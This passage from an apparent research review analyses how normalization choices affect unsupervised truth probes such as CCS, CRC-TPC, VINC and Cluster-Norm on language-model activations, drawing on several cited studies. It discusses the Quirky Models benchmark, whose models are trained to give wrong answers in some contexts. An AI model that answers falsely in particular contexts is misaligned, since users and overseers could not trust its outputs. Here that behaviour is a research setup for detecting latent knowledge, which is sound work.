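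CCS-Lib also adds learnable Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's score by one fitted number and adds another before applying the sigmoid. This is meant to resolve the sign ambiguity, since a negative multiplier swaps "Yes" and "No". The CCS loss is nearly the same for both signs, so the fit presumably needs some labeled examples. An unresolved sign can look like extreme seed spread, because a direction that scores 93% with one sign scores 7% with the other. Platt scaling fixes the sign but can't turn a probe for a rival feature into a probe for truth. The library also includes VINC, EleutherAI's extension of CRC-TPC, which avoids random starts by solving an eigenvalue problem, as DRC does.

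### Numerical noise

Even with a fixed seed, two runs can differ because computers round numbers. The same text can produce slightly different activations if the model processes it in a larger batch or stores numbers in a less precise format. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this effect on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri used labeled data to train 768 probes to detect sentiment or spam, training each with one batch size and number format and testing it with others.

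At the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons, and only 0.076% of verdicts changed. When only the batch size varied and the model used 32-bit numbers, no verdict changed. Probes on text generated by the model were less stable, because rounding sometimes changed a generated word and the two runs then continued with different text. By the twentieth generated token, 12.9% of verdicts changed in the cases where the texts had diverged. Contrast pairs avoid this problem because the researcher supplies the whole text.

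Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain standard deviations of 10 points or more, although Khatri did not test unsupervised probes. He trained each probe with a single seed, so his results do not allow a direct comparison between the effect of rounding and the variation across seeds. His probes also separated the classes well, which leaves few examples near the threshold, while a CCS probe on SNLI may have many more. A small change in the training activations could also, in principle, send a probe to a different solution if its starting direction lies close to the boundary between two solutions.

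Cluster-Norm may be more sensitive to rounding than CCS itself. In the widely used bfloat16 format, changing the batch size altered the examples' ten nearest neighbors, with an average overlap of 0.95 between the two sets. Khatri warns that this makes clustering-based methods more vulnerable to rounding than the probes he studied. HDBSCAN builds its clusters from distances between examples, so a pair near the edge of a cluster could fall inside it in one run and outside it in an otherwise identical run.

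## Prompts, datasets and the choice of statistics at test time

A probe trained on centered activations also needs them when it classifies new questions, so the researcher must choose which means to subtract. They can reuse the training set's means, compute new ones from the new data, or use the means of a cluster that each new pair resembles. This choice can completely change the probe's answers even though its weights stay the same.

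### How a shifted mean moves every score

Suppose that, along the probe's direction, the raw pair differences in the training data are 5 when "Yes" is right and 3 when "No" is right. Their mean is 4, so centering gives 1 and −1. The new questions use a different prompt, in which the appended answer contributes 6 instead of 4, so the raw differences are 7 and 5.

| Right answer | Raw score | Minus training mean (4) | Minus new mean if half are "Yes" (6) | Minus new mean if 90% are "Yes" (6.8) |
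|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| No | 5 | 1 | −1 | −1.8 |

With the training mean, both scores are above zero and the probe labels every question "Yes". The AUROC is still perfect, because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

Using the new data's own mean solves the problem if the labels are balanced. But if "Yes" is right for 90% of the new questions, the scores are 0.2 when "Yes" is right and −1.8 when "No" is right, and accuracy is 69% with the noise assumed in the section on imbalance. With the outdated training mean, the probe would score about 90% on the same questions by always answering "Yes". Choosing the mean by accuracy alone would therefore favor the training mean, even though the probe's answers would then not depend on which answer is right.

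Computing new means also requires a batch of questions. The mean of a single pair is the pair itself, so its centered score is always zero. With the same noise, the mean of ten pairs from a balanced source is typically off by 0.35, and the mean of a hundred by 0.11. To check claims one at a time, one could use the means of a reference batch of unlabeled questions in the same template, with the answer options shuffled to balance them.

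Burns and colleagues found in their 2022 paper that CCS sometimes does well when trained on a single contrast pair. If they had centered that pair with its own means, both activations would have been zero and the probe could have learned nothing from them. So either the means came from a larger set of questions, or the successful probes were close to random directions, which can also be accurate on easy datasets.

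### Testing a Cluster-Norm probe

Using matching statistics with Cluster-Norm would require assigning every new pair to a training cluster. Scikit-learn's HDBSCAN labels only the data it was fitted to, so the assignment would need an extra rule, such as choosing the nearest cluster mean. Laurito and colleagues instead normalize the test set as a whole. They want their probes to generalize, and a pair from a different dataset may not fit any training cluster. In their view, a probe should represent a feature of the unaltered activation space. Using the 2022 paper's normalization at test time also made their results comparable with earlier ones.

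But normalizing the test set as a whole brings back the distracting feature. In the earlier "Banana" example, Cluster-Norm left truth at 1 or −1 and reduced the combination of answer and word to zero, but in the test set the combination is 3 or −3 again. If a probe has weight 1 on truth and weight w on the combination, the sign of its output always matches the sign of truth only if w is between −⅓ and ⅓.

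The combination is zero in every training pair, so nothing in the training data pushes w toward zero. CRC-TPC gives no weight to a direction without variance, but CCS keeps most of the weight from its random start. In 4,096 dimensions, that weight is typically about 0.016 along any given direction, so it should do little harm. But real activations contain noise along the combination, and scaling within clusters can amplify it. A probe that fits this noise may learn a larger w and respond to the word at test time.

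The mismatch therefore makes the test harder and more informative. The accuracies of 77% for CCS and 81% for CRC-TPC with random words come from test data in which the word could still distort the probes' predictions. Scoring the same probes on test data normalized by cluster would show how much accuracy they lose when the word feature returns at test time.

Scaling causes a further problem, because it gives the same probe a different direction in each cluster's raw activations. For example, if two clusters have standard deviations of (1, 2) and (2, 1), a probe with θ = (1, 1) has the direction (1, 0.5) in the first and (0.5, 1) in the second, 37 degrees apart. If the whole test set has equal standard deviations on both coordinates, the direction there is (1, 1), 18 degrees from each. A probe trained this way therefore doesn't correspond to a single feature of the raw activations. Centering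 within clusters without scaling would avoid this.

### Separate means for each prompt template

Sometimes the researcher already knows the groups. Burns and colleagues used 8 to 13 prompt templates per dataset. They normally trained CCS on all of a dataset's templates together, but normalized each template separately. This normalization is the same calculation as Cluster-Norm, with templates in place of clusters.

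Grouping pairs by their known templates avoids several of the problems with clustering. No pair ends up in the wrong group or is left over as noise. If every question appears in every template, all groups also have the same label balance, so centering each group separately removes no more of the truth signal than centering the whole dataset does. HDBSCAN could instead split the pairs by their right answers. But templates cover only the differences the researcher introduced, so they would not help with a distractor like "Banana" that the researcher hadn't noticed.

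Subtracting separate means removes a template's constant effect on the activations and its effect on how much the appended answer shifts them. Like any normalization, this can't correct differences in the truth signal itself.

The 2022 paper's claim about prompt sensitivity depends on computing separate normalization statistics for each prompt. With this setup, CCS accuracy varied by 3.2 points across prompts. Burns and colleagues did not report the variation with a single set of means for all prompts, so we can't tell how much of the stability comes from the normalization.

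Their zero-shot results are suggestive because the threshold shift they used there is a similar correction. It reduced the average standard deviation across prompts from 6.9 to 6.1 points, mostly through two of the five models, DeBERTa (8.2 to 6.1) and UnifiedQA (9.6 to 7.1). The standard deviation stayed the same for GPT-J and rose slightly for RoBERTa and T5. Correcting the threshold can therefore make a method less sensitive to prompts, but it doesn't always do so.

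Laurito and colleagues used one template per dataset, as Farquhar and colleagues had done. Their CommonClaim test compared three wordings but did not mix them in one training set. If templates were mixed, one could train probes with groups from HDBSCAN and with groups from the true templates, then check whether the clusters recover the templates and whether the accuracies match.

### Penalizing disagreement between paraphrases

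VINC (Variance, Invariance, Negative Covariance) uses known paraphrases in the probe's objective, not only in the normalization. EleutherAI reasoned that a logically consistent person gives roughly the same credence to statements with similar meanings. It compared paraphrasing to altering images in computer vision, which changes an image's appearance but not what it depicts. It hypothesized that requiring similar scores for paraphrases would improve the probe.

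In their description of CCS-Lib, Laurito and colleagues explain the objective in words. VINC looks for a direction with high variance, a negative correlation between the two members of a pair, and similar scores for paraphrases. One formula that fits this description is

a·[Var(X̄) + Var(Ȳ)] − 2c·Cov(X̄, Ȳ) − b·D

where X̄ and Ȳ are the scores of a question's positive and negative completions, averaged over its paraphrases. D is the average variance of the scores among paraphrases of the same question, and a, b and c are weights that the researcher chooses. With one wording per question, D is zero, and setting a = c gives the CRC-TPC objective. Every term is quadratic in the direction w, so the best direction is the top eigenvector of a matrix, as in DRC. VINC-S adds a term that uses labels.

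An invented example with two templates shows what the paraphrase term adds. The table lists pair differences along four directions.

| Direction | Template A | Template B | Variance after separate centering | Disagreement after separate centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 or −1 | same as A | 1 | 0 |
| Answer combined with template | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth combined with template | 2 or −2 | opposite of A | 4 | 4 |
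| Political leaning | 1.5 or −1.5 | same as A | 2.25 | 0 |

Separate centering removes the combination of answer and template but leaves the combination of truth and template, which CRC-TPC would select. A probe along that direction would be right in one template and wrong in the other. VINC would reject this direction because its average over the two templates is zero and VINC penalizes disagreement between them. VINC's paraphrase term can remove a feature that centering can't, but it doesn't affect political leaning, which is the same in both wordings and still has more variance than truth.

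The measured benefit is small. On the Quirky Models benchmark, EleutherAI's best mixtures raised the average AUROC by less than 0.04 over the mixture equivalent to CRC-TPC. We can't attribute that gain to the paraphrase term, because the best mixtures also left out the negative covariance term.

### Transfer between datasets

Burns and colleagues trained and tested CCS on every pair of their ten datasets, normalizing each dataset separately. They could not reuse one dataset's means for all the others, because the mean activation of texts ending in "Yes" is a poor reference for texts ending in "positive". Their datasets were balanced, so computing new means did not remove the truth signal.

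For most datasets, a probe trained on another dataset did about as well as one trained on the same dataset. Probes trained on film reviews transferred about as well as those trained on topic classification. Burns and colleagues concluded that models may represent truth in a similar way across tasks.

The transfer test held only the probe's direction fixed. Burns and colleagues recomputed the means for each dataset, which reset the threshold, and took the better of the two sign assignments on each test set. A probe that got 30% of a new dataset right would therefore count as 70% accurate. The results are good evidence that a useful direction carries over, but they don't show that one fixed classifier works on all ten datasets. Burns and colleagues did not vary the normalization, so its contribution to transfer is unknown.

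They also trained probes on all datasets at once. Average accuracy rose only from 71.2% to 71.5%, but T0 gained 7 points and RoBERTa lost 2. On T5, the larger and more varied training set raised accuracy by about a point but doubled the standard deviation across prompts from 3 to 6 points.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, which introduced the Quirky Models benchmark. They fixed each probe's sign on its training data before transferring it. Their main test, like EleutherAI's, transfers probes from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, where the models have learned to make errors.

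CCS and CRC-TPC both had an AUROC of about 0.71, averaged over models and datasets. For comparison, a probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors had an AUROC of 0.53, and a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts had 0.87. When Mallen and colleagues trained the unsupervised probes on all examples, including Bob's, the AUROC on Bob's hard questions fell to about 0.58 for CCS and 0.65 for CRC-TPC, even though the added data came from the target context.

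Centering Alice's and Bob's prompts separately would remove the constant effect of the name, but probably not the main distraction, the answer the model has learned to give. In Bob's contexts, this answer varies from question to question, so subtracting a mean leaves most of the variation. Mallen and colleagues did not compare normalizations in this test. Training on all examples also added harder questions, so the mixture of names may not be the only reason for the drop.

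### Tiny error bars on three benchmarks

The low CCS scores in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* look very stable. The reported uncertainties on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca are apparently fractions, so they amount to at most 0.3 percentage points. (In Alpaca, the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses.)

This is weak evidence of how reliable a single probe would be. If the hyperparameters taken from the 2022 paper included its ten restarts, the restarts would have hidden much of the variation between seeds. The scores also use the best layer and the better sign for each benchmark, both chosen using the correct answers. Accuracy varied a lot by layer, so a researcher without labels could easily choose a worse layer.

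The test sets are small enough that the reported accuracies are less certain than they look. The standard error is about 1.5 points for an accuracy of 63% on 1,000 TruthfulQA questions, and about 1.6 points for 53% on the 933 Alpaca questions, which puts the Alpaca accuracy less than two standard errors above guessing. If ten probes guessed independently and each was scored with whichever sign gave the higher accuracy, the best would typically score about 53%, so the Alpaca result is no evidence that CCS found anything useful.

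The paper does not describe its normalization beyond the reference to the original hyperparameters, and does not compare alternatives. The low scores could come from centering that suited the data poorly, from distracting features, or from activations that represent the answer only weakly.

### Features more salient than truth

Canavan and colleagues compared normalizations in one experiment. In the rest of the paper, they only centered the activations, using the training set's means, and tested on questions in the same format, where those means should still fit.

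The prompts in the experiments on distracting features gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a math problem and asked whether the first was more correct. One version added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. The other versions changed the punctuation or tense of one solution.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Altering the punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by at most 5 points, and altering the tense changed it by at most 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three features to the model.

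In an appendix, they applied Cluster-Norm to the version with the professor. It did not appreciably improve the accuracy of CCS or CRC-TPC over whole-dataset normalization, though the test covered only one model and one distracting feature. Because this is an independent test of Cluster-Norm, the earlier statement that no later study had used the method needs correcting.

A plausible reason for the failure is that the prompts are hard to cluster by which solution the professor agrees with, which is what removing the professor's influence would require. No single word marks this difference, because the professor's answer is a different number in each problem. The pair averages also contain information about the problem itself, which may affect the distances HDBSCAN uses more than the professor's choice does. With random words, by contrast, the distracting word came last in the text and was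 one of only two words. Checking whether the clusters matched the professor's choice would show whether the clustering failed or whether removing the feature did not help.

The researcher knows which solution the professor supports in each of these prompts and could group the prompts accordingly. The professor's choice was random, so both groups should have roughly balanced answers. Centering each group separately would give an upper estimate of what perfect clusters could achieve. Real distracting features won't come with such labels, but the result would show whether better clustering is worth pursuing.

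Two other datasets contained natural distractions. On the political statements mentioned earlier, when the prompt asked about factual correctness, all methods followed political leaning except ensembles that combined many principal components instead of using only the top one. On online comments, the predictions matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. The only exception was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model labels examples over several rounds, with its earlier labels included in the prompt.

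Normalization can't fully explain these failures. Bootstrapped prompting uses no probe and no normalized activations, yet it also followed political leaning on the political statements. The model's answers may follow the same feature that dominates its activations.

Canavan and colleagues also normalized the scores of each probe in their ensembles to have a variance of 1 on the training set. This made the ensembles less accurate on the math problems with the professor, probably because equal variances give more influence to directions that are mostly noise.

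### Mixing two kinds of question

In another experiment, they mixed solutions to math problems with political claims with no objectively correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the claims. CCS instead separated the examples by dataset.

The choice of means affects the measure of confidence in this experiment. It is the share of the total variance that comes from variation within the math scores:

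½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G stands for the math scores, P for the scores of the political claims, and μ_G and μ_P for their averages. Suppose both sets of scores have a variance of 1 and their averages are 4 apart. The measure is then 0.5/5 = 10%. Centering each dataset separately makes both averages zero and raises the measure to 50%, without any change to the probe.

That would remove the separation by dataset, but it would not make the probe less confident about the political claims. It would also break the rules of the experiment, because knowing which dataset an example came from reveals whether it has an objective answer. In practice, a researcher may not be able to tell which questions have objective answers, and so could not form these groups.

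### Rewording and negation

Sadiekh and colleagues also used their pairs of harmful and safe statements to test whether CCS probes respond to a statement's meaning or only to its wording. In one dataset, the two statements in each pair differed by a negation such as "not". A mixed dataset also included pairs in which the safe statement was independently reworded. In a control dataset, the meaningless string "ttt" replaced "not". They tested 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters.

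Besides the Contradiction Index, they measured Polar Consistency, which compares the probability of accepting the safe statement with that of rejecting the harmful one, and the probability of rejecting the safe statement with that of accepting the harmful one. For models with at least 2 billion parameters, switching between negated and mixed pairs changed Polar Consistency by 0.030 and the Contradiction Index by 0.073 on average. Removing the meaning of "not" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. The probes were therefore much more sensitive to the loss of the negation than to rewording.

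This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only layers where the probes were at least 62.5% accurate. About half the layers in the larger models met that standard on the two main datasets, compared with only 19% in the smaller models. Sadiekh and colleagues also averaged ten training runs, which hides the variation between seeds. Encoder models varied less across layers than decoder models, and instruction-tuned models varied less than their base versions, but neither comparison measures variation between seeds.

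The conference paper reports normalizing and mean-centering all activations before training, but doesn't specify which groups had separate means. It doesn't compare alternatives, so it can't show whether normalization contributed to the stability under rewording.

Their negation dataset would suit such a comparison. "Not" appears in 47.5% of the safe statements and 52.8% of the harmful ones. If "Yes" is the right answer for safe statements, centering statements with and without "not" separately would keep more than 99% of the salience of truth while removing the average effect of the negation. Centering safe and harmful statements separately would remove the truth signal completely, because every statement in a group would have the same right answer.
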